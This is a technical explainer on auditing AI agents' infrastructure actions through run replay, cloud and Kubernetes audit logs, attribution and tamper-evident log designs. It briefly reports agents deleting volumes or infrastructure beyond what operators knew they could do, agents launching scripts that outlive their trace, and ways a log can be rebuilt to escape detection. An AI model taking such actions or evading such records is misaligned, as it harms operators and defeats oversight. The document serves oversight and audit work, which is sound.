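Agents often repeat a request and correctly get a different answer. The scaling agent might check the pool before and after the resize and receive 12, then 6. Both requests have the same key, so the key alone can't determine which answer to return. Bernstein's *deterministic replay*, the documentation of another agent tool, describes a solution for model calls. The tool's key consists of the model, prompt, provider, temperature and maximum answer length. The tool keeps the answers for each key in a queue and returns them in their recorded order. If the agent makes more requests with the same key than it did in the original run, the replay has diverged.

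Simpler tools ignore the content of each call and return the recorded answers in a fixed order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that this breaks when a revised agent makes two harmless reads in the opposite order, because each read then receives the other's answer. The paper proposes matching on the call's arguments and on a simulated session state. The session state is essential for infrastructure because a read cannot swap places with a resize. A check made after the resize has to return 6.

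Strict ordering helps when reconstructing an incident. The agent's code has not changed, so a call out of order is a sign that something else in the replay differs from the original run. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, also treats a recorded call that the replay never uses as a failure. This catches steps the replayed agent skipped, which a check for unmatched requests alone would miss. Looser matching suits tests of a changed agent, where developers expect some calls to change order.

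### What a faithful replay depends on

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system called SymTrace that replays a run up to a chosen step and then lets the model and tools run live. They state four conditions for the replayed part to match the original:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration stay the same.
2. The agent's software is deterministic, so the same state, input and answer always lead to the same next step.
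3. The recording contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The replay checks the position and content of each request before it returns an answer, and afterwards checks a hash of each replayed step.

The model does not have to be deterministic, because the replay never calls it. Scheduling appears in the third condition because several agents may work at once. If one agent adds two nodes to a pool of 12 and another halves the pool, the result is 7 nodes if the addition comes first and 8 if the halving does. SymTrace records the order but does not control it during replay, so the replay stops if the agents act in a different order.

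*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) approaches the same problem by sorting everything a step depends on into three classes. The first contains deterministic dependencies, which replay can recompute, such as the check that 35% is below 40%. The second contains dependencies that change over time but can be stored as a snapshot, such as the utilisation reading or the model's response. The third contains dependencies that may vary and were not captured, so replay cannot reproduce them.

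Rhodes and Kang, who work for the software company AlphaBitCore, prove that a replay reaches the same result and makes the same lasting changes if the software is deterministic and the record declares every dependency. The proof is sound given those assumptions, but the second is hard to verify because, as they acknowledge, nobody can detect an undeclared dependency from the trace alone. For example, the agent's code might read a local setting called `MAX_CUT` that the recorder doesn't know about. If the setting has changed since the incident, the replay will probably diverge and reveal the problem. If it hasn't, the replay will match and the gap will go unnoticed. They tested speed, storage and the detection of altered traces, and left replay fidelity over a 30-day archive to later work.

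Luan and colleagues also explain that replaying the stored success message for a write does not change the outside system. If an investigator replayed the server-pool run through step 5 and then let the agent continue live, the agent would have a message confirming the resize, but the pool would still have 12 nodes. Before letting the agent continue, the investigator would have to restore the pool from a saved state or repeat the resize in a test environment.

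### Asking the model again

Some investigators skip the recording and give the same task to the same model, hoping to see the same behaviour. Vendors and researchers may also call this replay. An earlier paper on the same recorder, *NovaFabric* (2026), lists four modes of replay and claims determinism only for the one that substitutes stored model responses. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay with a frozen environment or fixed rules for tool responses. Readers of a report that an incident "replayed successfully" need to know which kind of replay the investigators used.

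People often set the temperature to zero to try to make a rerun exact. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. The output would repeat if the scores were identical on every run, but they may not be.

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total because of rounding. Computers store most fractions and large numbers to a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point. With three significant digits, for instance, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

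A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can affect how the software divides up the sums, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. Usually this makes no difference. But if the model is choosing a new pool size and "6" scores 18.402 while "8" scores 18.401, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different number.

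Batch-invariant inference removes this source of variation by performing the additions in the same order regardless of batch size. It usually makes inference somewhat slower. An operator who runs an open model on their own machines can turn it on, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to offer it. It helps with an incident only if it was on during the original run, and it can't compensate for a later change of hardware or model.

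The provider of a hosted model can also retire it, or update it under the same name without telling customers. Luan and colleagues requested `deepseek-v4-flash` at temperature zero for all their experiments but had no confirmed record of which version the server was running, so they decline to attribute reproducibility to the name or the temperature setting. *Replayable Financial Agents* notes that a seed, the number that fixes a sequence of random choices, does not guarantee reproducibility either. *Pollard* (2026) describes independent reruns of its hosted experiments as new stochastic experiments, a description that fits most live reruns.

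To measure how much reruns can vary, Luan and colleagues took 54 web tasks that a team of agents had completed and reran each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. This failure rate is high for temperature zero, but it reflects both variation in the model and changes on the websites. In one case, Wikipedia's interface answered the original request but rejected one from the replay because requests were coming too often.

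Another case isolates the model better. SymTrace rebuilt the same history three times and each time let the model answer live, with no tool calls in between. The model gave three different unsupported answers, which rules out the websites as the cause of the differences. One case can't establish how often this happens, and because the server version was unknown, it can't distinguish batching from an update as the cause.

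Replaying the recorded steps helps reproduce a failure even when the rest of the run is live. Across 536 failed runs, restarting from the beginning reproduced the same failure in 68% of attempts, while replaying up to the failing step and continuing live reproduced it in 81%. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps and 26 points when it covered at least nine. Another language model judged whether two failures were the same. The researchers audited 72 of its judgments and disagreed with five, where the model had missed a real reproduction.

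Counterfactual replay often requires running the model live, because the recording doesn't contain the model's response to a changed input. It therefore requires more records than run replay. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six preconditions, including the exact model version, the full input, the sampling settings or known limits on their variation, the permissions in force, and enough information to recreate the environment and the tools' side effects. An investigator who has only the model's name can still run the experiment, but may be testing a different model from the one recorded.

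### Counting matches in AppWorld

Even without a live model, the number of successful replays depends on what one compares. In a November 2026 study, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu tested this using AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music, payment and other apps for evaluating agents. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by a GPT-4o agent and executed the agent's code without calling the model again.

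They replayed each run twice under each of two settings, for a total of 284 attempts. The first setting used the archive's declared seed of 123. The second also reset the random number generator to 123 before every step. A run counted as a match only if both attempts reproduced the printed output, the recorded database changes, and the verdict and test counts from AppWorld's automatic grader. 42 runs matched under the first setting and 68 under the second.

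Most of the difference came from logins. AppWorld's login code picks a random expiry time for each access token, and some programs print it. Of the 29 runs that failed to match in the first setting, 25 stopped at such text. Runs with at most one login all matched under both settings. Of the 30 runs with repeated logins, one matched under the first setting and 27 matched under the second.

Liu and Lu then let the 25 stopped runs continue. In 24 of them, the final database changes and verdict matched the archive, and the last one never finished within the time limit. The choice of comparison therefore changes the result considerably:

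| What has to match | Seed of 123 | Seed also reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Someone could correctly report the same replays in the first setting as either 59% or 99% faithful, depending on what they compare. The database comparison is the most relevant for reconstructing effects. The printed text also matters for understanding a live agent, because a model that reads a different expiry time might respond differently.

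The four runs that separate the first setting from the second in the middle row are the most worrying, because their databases differed even though their printed output and verdict matched. Liu and Lu checked the stored rows to make sure that the changes hadn't just been written in a different order, and found that the contents of the phone database themselves differed. A replay that checked only what the agent saw and whether it passed would have missed the difference.

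The high count in the second setting suggests that the original system handled random numbers in a similar way, but Liu and Lu do not claim to have shown this. They also found that a simple export made after the grader had run could read from the wrong copy of the database, which would have reduced the 68 matches to 58. Saving the changes before grading avoided the problem.

The study covers one old version of AppWorld and one agent, so its percentages are weak evidence about infrastructure agents in general. A smaller check on 12 runs from another benchmark found no discrepancies.

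### The same response with a different database

A replay can pass every check and still hide a difference. In one run with 1,365 requests to the simulated apps, both settings reproduced the output, database changes and verdict, and the database rows were the same in both reconstructions. Liu and Lu then added the same call to each reconstruction, asking the music app to send a password reset code to the same address. Both calls succeeded and returned the same message, but the databases now differed.

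The app had generated and stored a random reset code but left it out of the response. The two random number generators had reached different positions during the replay, so they produced different codes. When Liu and Lu gave both generators the same seed just before the call, the difference disappeared in both repetitions. The difference was harmless here because either code would have worked.

A hidden value can do more harm when a later step depends on it. For example, an agent might create a storage volume in a cloud account and later delete it by its identifier, which the provider generates at random. If the run is replayed in a test copy of the account, the new volume might be `vol-91c` where the original was `vol-7f3`. The recorded deletion will then fail because `vol-7f3` doesn't exist in the test copy, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that it failed in the original run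 too.

Liu and Lu found a more consequential difference in the same run, which logged in 20 times. In the original and in the replay with constant resets, every login produced the same access token because the clock and random numbers were the same each time. The other replay produced 20 different tokens but still passed, because the program printed only the first token.

Liu and Lu tested whether this mattered by adding a short program that logged out with the current token and then tried to use the first one. Where the tokens were identical, logging out had revoked the first token, and the app refused both a read and a write. Where they differed, the first token still worked, and the program added an entry to a playlist. An investigator using these replays to find out whether a logout had ended an agent's access would get opposite answers. Both reconstructions refused access when Liu and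 Lu forced the tokens to be the same, and both allowed it when the tokens were forced to differ, although only one of the two planned repetitions of that last test finished.

### How much of the run to replay

Designers disagree about whether an audit system should re-run the agent. Fatmi excludes the agent's reasoning from replay, arguing that replay requires determinism and the reasoning is probabilistic, opaque and unstable over time. This lets an auditor check an old permission decision even if the agent's software and model no longer exist. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) also separates the agent's proposals from the permission decisions in its experiments. It collects the proposals once and runs them through many sets of permission rules, so that random changes in the agent do not distort the comparison.

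Fatmi's objection is convincing against asking the model again, but much weaker against run replay, which stores the model's output so that it can be repeated. The remaining question is whether the additional records are worth having.

Re-running the agent from a recording is useful when the fault may lie in the software around the model. Suppose the model proposed cutting the staging pool to 6 nodes, but a bug in the agent's code dropped the word "staging" and sent the request to production. Policy replay would confirm that the rules allowed a cut in production. Run replay would let an engineer follow the proposal through the code and find the line that dropped the word. If the model itself had chosen production, run replay would show that, but not why.

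*reproducible agent trajectory*, an essay on runs that produce software changes, goes further. It calls for replays that match byte for byte, and argues that they could expose a history fabricated after the event and confirm the agent's reasoning. Such a replay can expose a careless forgery, in which the recorded steps do not lead to the recorded result. But if a careful forger wrote model responses that led to that result, the replay would still match, because it only looks up the recorded responses. For the same reason, a replay can confirm what the software did with the model's responses, but not the reasoning behind them.

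Recording a whole run takes more storage than keeping its permission decisions. Many agents send the entire conversation to the model with every call. If a run has 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the requests total 2.55 million tokens, or roughly 10 megabytes of text. Storing each addition once would reduce this to about 0.4 megabytes. Rhodes and Kang report 1.1 kilobytes for a typical run of eight events, but their table excludes the captured inputs that replay needs, even though they say elsewhere that these inputs make up most of the figure. They estimate that the inputs of an agent with long prompts could add 10 to 100 times as much. At their example rate of 10,000 runs a day, a month of records would then grow from 330 megabytes to between 3.6 and 33 gigabytes.

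That still costs little to store, but sensitive content is a more serious problem. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file, so a complete recording of that run would probably have contained a working credential for the company's whole Railway account. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* takes its test data from redacted production traces and has an expert review them. Redaction has to be consistent, because if the recorder replaces a token with asterisks in the stored request but not in the request made during replay, the two will no longer match.

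*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an intermediate approach, which reconstructs what the agent could have known at a given moment without replaying the model. This requires a record of the documents the agent retrieved, the filters applied to them, and the source text and software version behind any summary. For the server pool, an investigator could establish that the agent had a utilisation figure of 35% and no warning about how old the figure was, but could not step through the code that handled the model's answer.

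An operator might want more than one kind of record because the uses differ. Developers already record runs for routine testing, as Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes, and *Chronicle* (2026) replays past runs with selected steps live to test a proposed fix. For infrastructure, an operator could keep decision records for every change and full recordings only for agents with permission to delete or overwrite data. This rule can miss agents whose permissions are broader than the operator thinks. Nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete volumes, so the rule might have left that run without a full recording.

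## What the action did to the infrastructure

The recording of the server-pool run ends with the provider's response, "accepted", which means only that the provider took on the job. Cloud providers commonly reply to such a request at once and then spend minutes removing machines, so the agent may have finished its run before the first node disappeared. To find out what changed, an investigator needs records that the agent did not write, because its tool log contains only its requests and the responses it received.

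### Twelve nodes, then eight, then eleven

Suppose the pool runs Kubernetes, software that spreads applications across a group of machines. The provider tries to remove six of the twelve nodes but removes only four. Kubernetes blocks the removal of the other two because they run copies of a payments service, and the operator has set a minimum number of copies that must stay up. That leaves 8 nodes to carry about 7.4 nodes' worth of work, since the true utilisation was 62%, not the recorded 35%. An autoscaler, a program that adjusts the size of the pool to the load, targets 70% utilisation. It divides 7.44 by 0.70, gets 10.6, rounds up to 11 and adds three nodes.

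| Provider's clock | Event | Nodes | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01:53 | Provider accepts the resize to 6 | 12 | 62% |
| 14:02:05 to 14:02:41 | Provider removes four nodes | 8 | 93% |
| 14:02:44 | Kubernetes refuses to clear two more | 8 | 93% |
| 14:04:10 | Autoscaler sets the pool to 11 | 8 | 93% |
| 14:06:30 | Three new nodes start work | 11 | 68% |

The pool ran at 93% for nearly four minutes, during which customers may have waited longer to pay. Neither the success message nor the final node count shows this. The message indicated that the pool had 6 nodes, while a later count would find 11, which might suggest that the agent had removed one. The final count is an especially poor guide because the autoscaler's rule also gives 11 for the original pool at the same load, so the pool might have ended at 11 even if the agent had done nothing.

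The two refusals, which enforced the minimum for the payments service, prevented an overload that the policy engine had permitted. Without them, six nodes would have had to run at 124%.

### Where to look

The largest cloud providers log requests to their control planes and record changes to resources without any setup by the customer. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes this log, Microsoft documents the equivalent for Azure, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* adds that customers cannot turn Google's version off. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* classes operations on the data inside a resource as "data events", which CloudTrail does not log by default. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* gives a similar default for every service except BigQuery, its analytics database.

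| Record | On without any setup | Has to be switched on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | Changes to resources and their configuration, for 90 days | Data events; longer storage |
| Azure activity log | Creations, updates and deletions, for 90 days | Resource logs; longer storage |
| Google Cloud audit logs | Configuration changes by users and by Google's own systems | Data access, except in BigQuery |
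| Kubernetes audit log | Nothing | Everything, through a policy file |

When an agent deletes a whole table from AWS's DynamoDB database service, CloudTrail logs the deletion by default, but it logs deletions of individual items only if the customer has already switched on data events. Switching them on after the incident does not recover the missing entries, and according to AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail*, new logging settings take time to spread through its systems.

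Log entries also arrive late. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes after the call, without guaranteeing it, and Microsoft gives 3 to 20 minutes for Azure. A responder who searches two minutes after a deletion may therefore find nothing even though the deletion happened. Entries can also be corrected later. *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes an addendum in which AWS fills in a missing value or corrects a wrong one and gives the reason, so an investigator who exported the log on the first day should export it again.

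Kubernetes needs more preparation. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the software logs no requests until an administrator supplies a policy file. The file sets the level of detail for each kind of request: metadata only, metadata and the request body, or metadata and both the request and response bodies. AWS's managed Kubernetes service does not export the logs by default, so the customer must also turn on export. The logs arrive within a few minutes, but AWS describes the delivery as best effort.

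The audit log's level of detail can determine whether anyone can work out what an action did. Suppose an agent replaces the configuration of a service that runs ten copies and leaves out the number of copies. Kubernetes fills in the default, which is one, and shuts down the other nine. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* explains that the log stores the request body as it arrived, before the software adds defaults or lets other components modify it. The logged request would therefore not include the number of copies. The response body would show it as 1, but the log records response bodies only at its most detailed level.

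Kubernetes can lose audit entries during busy periods. When it sends entries to an outside service, it holds up to 10,000 of them in a buffer and by default sends at most 400 per batch and an average of ten batches a second. If agents caused 6,000 entries a second, the buffer would gain 2,000 a second and overflow after about five seconds, and Kubernetes would drop the entries that didn't fit. An administrator can choose a stricter mode in which a request fails if Kubernetes cannot log its arrival. Kubernetes also counts the entries lost to export errors, and an investigator should check that count before concluding from a missing entry that no request was made.

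Terraform, the tool used in the DataTalks.Club deletion, first computes a plan, which lists the changes it would make, and then applies it. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, advises customers to route every change by an agent through its hosted version, where the run history keeps the plan, the policy results, the approvals and the record of the apply step. HashiCorp is recommending its own product, but the distinction between plan and apply is useful because a plan that lists six removals overstates the effect if the apply step fails after four.

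Some providers also keep a history of each resource, which can show an action's effect more directly than a list of requests. According to Microsoft, an investigator can open an entry in Azure's activity log and see changes to the resource up to 30 minutes before and after the operation. Another Microsoft page gives the example of a virtual machine's size before and after a change. For a busy resource, that hour may include changes unrelated to the agent.

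The cloud provider's log is little help in reconstructing changes inside a database, because `DELETE` commands usually go straight to the database software. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, writes every change to an internal log for crash recovery, but it reuses the log's space unless the operator archives old segments. By default, it does not log the text of ordinary commands. An investigator may have a backup from midnight and a damaged table at noon, but no record of which command damaged it.

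An agent's own record of its database work can fill part of that gap. *The flight recorder* (ArunBlobeater, 2026) describes a health check that the author's product, AgentDBA, ran on a test installation of Microsoft's SQL Server. The run took 11.2 seconds and involved six decisions, two made by ordinary code and four by the model. For each check, AgentDBA stored the raw database rows beside the short summary the model received, so a reviewer can see whether the summary left anything out. But the run only read from the server, and the agent's software wrote the record, so a reviewer investigating a deletion would still want the database's own log.

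Operating-system traces cover the machine where the agent ran. They can record which programs started other programs, which files they opened and which addresses they contacted. At PocketOS, such a trace could have shown when the agent's process opened the file with the token. It would not normally have shown the `volumeDelete` request itself, because programs encrypt their web traffic before the operating system sends it. Linux can record program launches and file access, but on most installations an administrator has to write the rules first.

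### From the decision to the call

The investigator first matches the permission decision to the call that carried it out. The scaling agent's code put the label 48213 in its resize request. If the decision record contains the same label and the provider's log includes the request's parameters, the investigator can match the two directly by that label.

The AWS service that receives a request also generates an ID for it and returns that ID with its response. If the connection drops after AWS has accepted the resize, the agent has no ID to store, but its own label is already in the request. CloudTrail omits a request's parameters entirely when they exceed 100 kilobytes. A resize request is much smaller than that, but a request to build a whole environment might exceed the limit.

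The label often isn't passed on beyond the first service. To shrink the pool, the provider's resizing service sends further requests to clear and delete individual machines, and each request gets a new ID. The investigator has to match these to the original request by pool name, node identifiers and times. That match is an inference, so it is worth checking whether anything else was removing nodes from the pool at the time.

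### Who made the call

Railway's log may have identified the PocketOS caller only by its token. On AWS, people and programs often share a role, a set of permissions they take on temporarily, and the role's name doesn't show which of them used it. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes a remedy called source identity, a string of up to 64 characters that the caller supplies when taking on the role. Nobody can change it during the session, and it persists if the caller uses that role to take on another. A value such as `scaling-agent.run-731+mlopez` would identify the agent, the run and the engineer it acted for.

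AWS does not control what the source identity value contains. If the agent's code chooses it, CloudTrail records only what the agent claimed, so the operator should have the login system supply the value and reject any other. CloudTrail also doesn't capture source identity when an AWS service acts on a user's behalf. In a server pool like the one in the example, the log might show the engineer's name for the original resize but only the resizing service's name for the four removals.

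AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes sessions in which CloudTrail logs a person's user ID with every action taken under the role. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes a field that contains an outside company's account number if that company's product made the change with delegated access. Kubernetes records the user who logged in and the user on whose behalf the request ran in separate fields, which suits an agent that logs in as itself and acts for an engineer. It also logs the name of the calling program, but Kubernetes warns against trusting that name because the client supplies it. The client can also fake every network address in the entry except the last.

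Attribution is hardest when an agent uses a person's credentials on that person's own laptop, because both then have the same identity and address. A matching call in the agent's trace is strong evidence that the agent made the request, but a missing call is weaker evidence that the person did, because the agent might have started a script that kept running after the trace ended. An operating-system trace could show whether the command came from the agent's process or the person's terminal. Without one, investigators can conclude only that someone or something with these credentials made the change. HashiCorp's hosted Terraform avoids the problem for changes that pass through it by issuing cloud credentials for each run and revoking them at the end.

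### Putting the events in order

CloudTrail entries do not appear in any specific order, and AWS notes that a log file can contain records written at any time before its delivery. An investigator has to sort them by timestamp, but CloudTrail records when a request was completed, whereas Kubernetes records both when a request arrived and when it reached the current stage of handling. If two requests overlap, the one that started first can easily finish after the other.

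Clocks on different machines may also disagree. Suppose the agent's trace shows that it sent the resize request at 14:02:13.0 and received the response at 14:02:13.4, but the provider's log shows that the request completed at 14:01:53.2. If the timestamps are taken literally, the first node disappeared at 14:02:05, five seconds before the agent began its run at 14:02:10, so someone else appears to have removed the nodes.

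The provider must have handled the request after the agent sent it and before the answer came back. If the agent's clock is ahead by δ seconds, then

14:02:13.0 ≤ 14:01:53.2 + δ ≤ 14:02:13.4

which puts δ between 19.8 and 20.2. Subtracting 20 seconds from every time in the trace moves it onto the provider's clock, to within 0.2 seconds, provided that neither clock jumped during the run. The other calls in the run each give a range of their own. If the ranges do not overlap, the offset changed along the way or the investigator has matched the wrong entries.

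An auditor can order some events without relying on a clock. For example, if the autoscaler's log contains a reading of 8 nodes, the autoscaler took that reading after the fourth removal.

### Comparing before and after

Comparing node identifiers reveals much more about a change than comparing node counts. Suppose the pool contained nodes n1 to n12 before the change and n5 to n15 afterwards. The count fell only from 12 to 11, but n1 to n4 are gone, n13 to n15 are new, and eight of the original machines are still running.

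The lists still don't reveal the two refusals or the minutes at 8 nodes, which appear only in the logs. But the lists provide a check on the logs, because the logged changes should account for the difference:

12 − 4 + 3 = 11

If the log had contained only three removals, the sum would have been 12, and the investigator would know to look for a missing entry, a node that failed on its own, or a change made by another route. Matching each identifier is safer than matching the total, because a missing removal and a missing addition would cancel out in the total.

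An operator who wants to reconstruct an action's effects on a server pool should store a list of the nodes that were in the pool before the action, along with the snapshot used for the decision. The policy engine's snapshot contained only a node count and a utilisation figure, which were enough to replay the decision but not to identify the machines.

### Automatic reactions and dependent systems

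The provider's log records the autoscaler's request for 11 nodes under the autoscaler's own identity, with no reference to the agent. Whether the request was an effect of the agent's action depends on what the autoscaler would have done if the agent had not acted. With 12 nodes and the same load, the autoscaler's rule also gives 11, so it would not have added any nodes. The agent's cut therefore caused the three additions. If the load had instead risen to 9 nodes' worth, the rule would have given 13 with or without the cut, and the autoscaler would have added one node even if the agent had left the pool at 12.

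Some reactions come much later and leave no entry in CloudTrail, the AWS log where an investigator would first look. With a single configuration change, an agent can set a rule on a bucket in Amazon's storage service, S3, that deletes files after one day. S3 applies the rule and deletes the files the next day. The China edition of AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* announces that, from 21 December 2026, CloudTrail will deliver these lifecycle events to customers who already log S3 data events. Until then, they appear only in S3's separate access logs.

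The investigator would examine dependent systems in the same way. For the server pool, this would mean checking the payments service's response times and failed payments between 14:02:41 and 14:06:30, and then checking whatever relies on that service. A slow payments service might have led a shop's website to send some payments twice. The evidence gets weaker with each step, since a slow response at 14:05 can have other causes, and comparing it with the same minutes on an ordinary day helps only a little.

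### Retries and changes outside the managed path

If the provider's "accepted" response never reached the agent, the agent's code would time out and resend the request at 14:05. The autoscaler has set the pool to 11 in the meantime, so the second request would start a new cut from 11 to 6. The agent's trace would show one failure and one success, but the provider would have accepted two requests. If both requests carry the label 48213 and the provider checks for repeats, it can ignore the second.

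Counting log entries can overstate how many machines or actions were involved. The resizing service may ask Kubernetes every few seconds to clear the two protected nodes, so twenty refusals can concern only two machines. Kubernetes can also write an entry for each stage of one request, all with the same audit ID. When an action on AWS involves two customers' accounts, each account receives its own entry, and only a shared event ID shows that both entries describe the same action.

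Managed records also omit changes made outside the tool that keeps them. Suppose the operator defines the pool in Terraform with 12 nodes. The scaling agent called the provider's interface directly, so Terraform's run history omits the cut. The next time someone runs Terraform, perhaps for an unrelated change, it may find 11 nodes instead of the configured 12 and propose adding one. If an engineer approves that plan without reading it, Terraform adds the node and the run history attributes the change to the engineer.

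An investigator looking for such direct calls in AWS's free event history can search only one account and one Region at a time, and can filter by only one attribute besides the time range. If a credential reaches many accounts and Regions, as an account-wide token might, the investigator has to repeat the search in each one, unless a combined event store was set up beforehand.

### A network device

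*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes making the agent that manages routers and switches collect the evidence of its own effects. Smith and Pai work at the networking company Arrcus. Their document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. It is not a standard, and the task force has not endorsed it. It gives two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026, both of which have passed. The draft refers to operational experience but reports no tests.

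The draft requires the agent to save the state of its target before any change, in enough detail to restore it. If it cannot, it must not act. After the change, it must take new measurements and run its fault detection again. The detector normally suppresses repeats of the same alarm for 300 seconds, so this check must bypass the filter. Otherwise the repair could look successful only because the alarm was suppressed.

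The agent's record has to include the fault that prompted the action, the full exchange with the model, the state before and after, the outcome, and whether a person approved it, but not who that person was. The draft recommends keeping these records for at least 365 days, about four times as long as AWS and Azure keep theirs by default.

The snapshots cover only the target of the action. Suppose the agent switches off a network link that is producing errors. The errors stop because the link no longer carries traffic, and in the fresh measurements the fault may well appear to be fixed. But the traffic has moved to another router, whose links are now overloaded. The draft restricts the agent to changes on its own device, which limits the damage it can do directly, but an investigator would need measurements from the neighbouring devices to see the overload.

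### Rollbacks are changes too

The draft has the agent automatically restore the saved state if the target's condition hasn't improved. A later passage instead requires a deterioration of at least warning severity, so a repair that made no difference would be rolled back under the first rule but not the second. An investigator would have to find out which rule the software followed.

A rollback can return the infrastructure to its state before the original action, even though the link was down for 90 seconds. The draft lists "rolled back" as a possible outcome of the original action and recommends a notification for every rollback, but it does not explicitly call for a separate record of the rollback with its own snapshots. Such a record would help if an engineer had changed the link's settings during those 90 seconds, because restoring the older state would erase that change. Smith and Pai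 forbid the agent from overriding a person's configuration change, but their rollback procedure has no step that checks for one.

Setting the server pool back to 12 would not restore the original pool either. The provider would add a twelfth machine to the autoscaler's 11 nodes, but n1 to n4 would still be gone, along with any files stored only on their disks.

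## Whether the records are complete and unaltered

An investigator who reconstructs the server-pool cut from stored logs assumes four things about them:

- Nobody altered an entry after the recorder wrote it.
- Nobody removed an entry.
- Every relevant action produced an entry.
- Each entry was true when the recorder wrote it.

Vendors often describe a log as tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave a visible mismatch. Such a log helps reveal altered or removed entries, but not actions that nobody recorded or entries that were false from the start.

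| Technique | Unaltered | None removed | Every action recorded | True when written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Unless someone rebuilds the log | Unless someone rebuilds the log | No | No |
| Signature on each entry | If the signing key is safe | No | No | No, but shows whose key signed |
| Outside copy of the log's hash | For entries it covers | For entries it covers | No | No |
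| Write-once storage | Until the lock expires | Until the lock expires | No | No |
| Second log kept by another party | Reveals differences | Reveals differences | For actions that party can see | Reveals contradictions |
| Fact signed by its source | If the signing key is safe | No | No | If the source is right |

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose the log of the server-pool cut has three entries, with hashes shortened to four characters:

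| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pool has 12 nodes at 35% | None | 7a1c |
| 2 | Policy v41 allows a cut to 6 | 7a1c | e904 |
| 3 | Provider accepts the resize | e904 | 2bd6 |

Each entry stores the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers both that and its content. If someone changes "6" to "8" in entry 2, the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 51f8. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, e904, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also creates a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7a1c.

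Nothing follows entry 3, so someone can change or delete it without creating a mismatch. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing both the edit and the deletion of the final event. The 90% detection rate depends on the positions they chose, because only the final event was exposed. But that event can be the most important one, such as an infrastructure deletion that ended the run.

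### Proving that one entry belongs to a log

An operator may want to show a customer one entry and keep the rest confidential. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The customer hashes entry 3, combines the result with h₄, combines that with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the final hash with a root obtained from a source they trust. The customer does not see any of the other entries.

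Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, which take 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Proofs in working systems may be somewhat larger. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to agents, cites a design by Crosby and Wallach with 3-kilobyte proofs for 80 million events. The hashes alone would take 864 bytes.

An auditor can also use a Merkle log to check that today's version extends yesterday's without changing or removing anything. The auditor needs only yesterday's root and a short proof, not a full copy of the log. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on such proofs.

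If a neighbouring entry has few possible contents, the customer can recover it by hashing each possibility until one matches the entry's hash, as an investigator can with a tiny snapshot. Adding a random value to every entry before hashing prevents this.

### When someone controls the whole log

An administrator with full access to the three-entry log can change entry 2, put its new hash in entry 3 and recompute the rest to produce a valid chain. They can rebuild a Merkle tree the same way. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created alternative versions of their log at ten positions, checking the chain or the tree detected none of them, but comparing the logs with hashes published outside the system detected all ten.

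Signatures limit who can rebuild the log. Anyone can check a signature with the recorder's public key, but only someone with the private key can produce one. Signatures give little protection if the private key is on the same server as the log, because an intruder who takes over the server gets both. They also don't stop the operator from rebuilding the log, because the operator owns the key.

A copy of the latest hash kept outside the operator's control makes the operator's changes detectable too. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that provides the log's current hash on request so that it can be stored elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that without such a copy, a privileged user could rewrite the whole log undetected. If an auditor received the hash 2bd6 at 14:03, a rebuilt chain with a different hash at that point will not match.

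An intruder can still alter entries written since the last copy. If an agent produces one event per second and the recorder publishes a hash every 100 events, an intruder can rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing at that rate would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They measured the computation required but assumed the prices.

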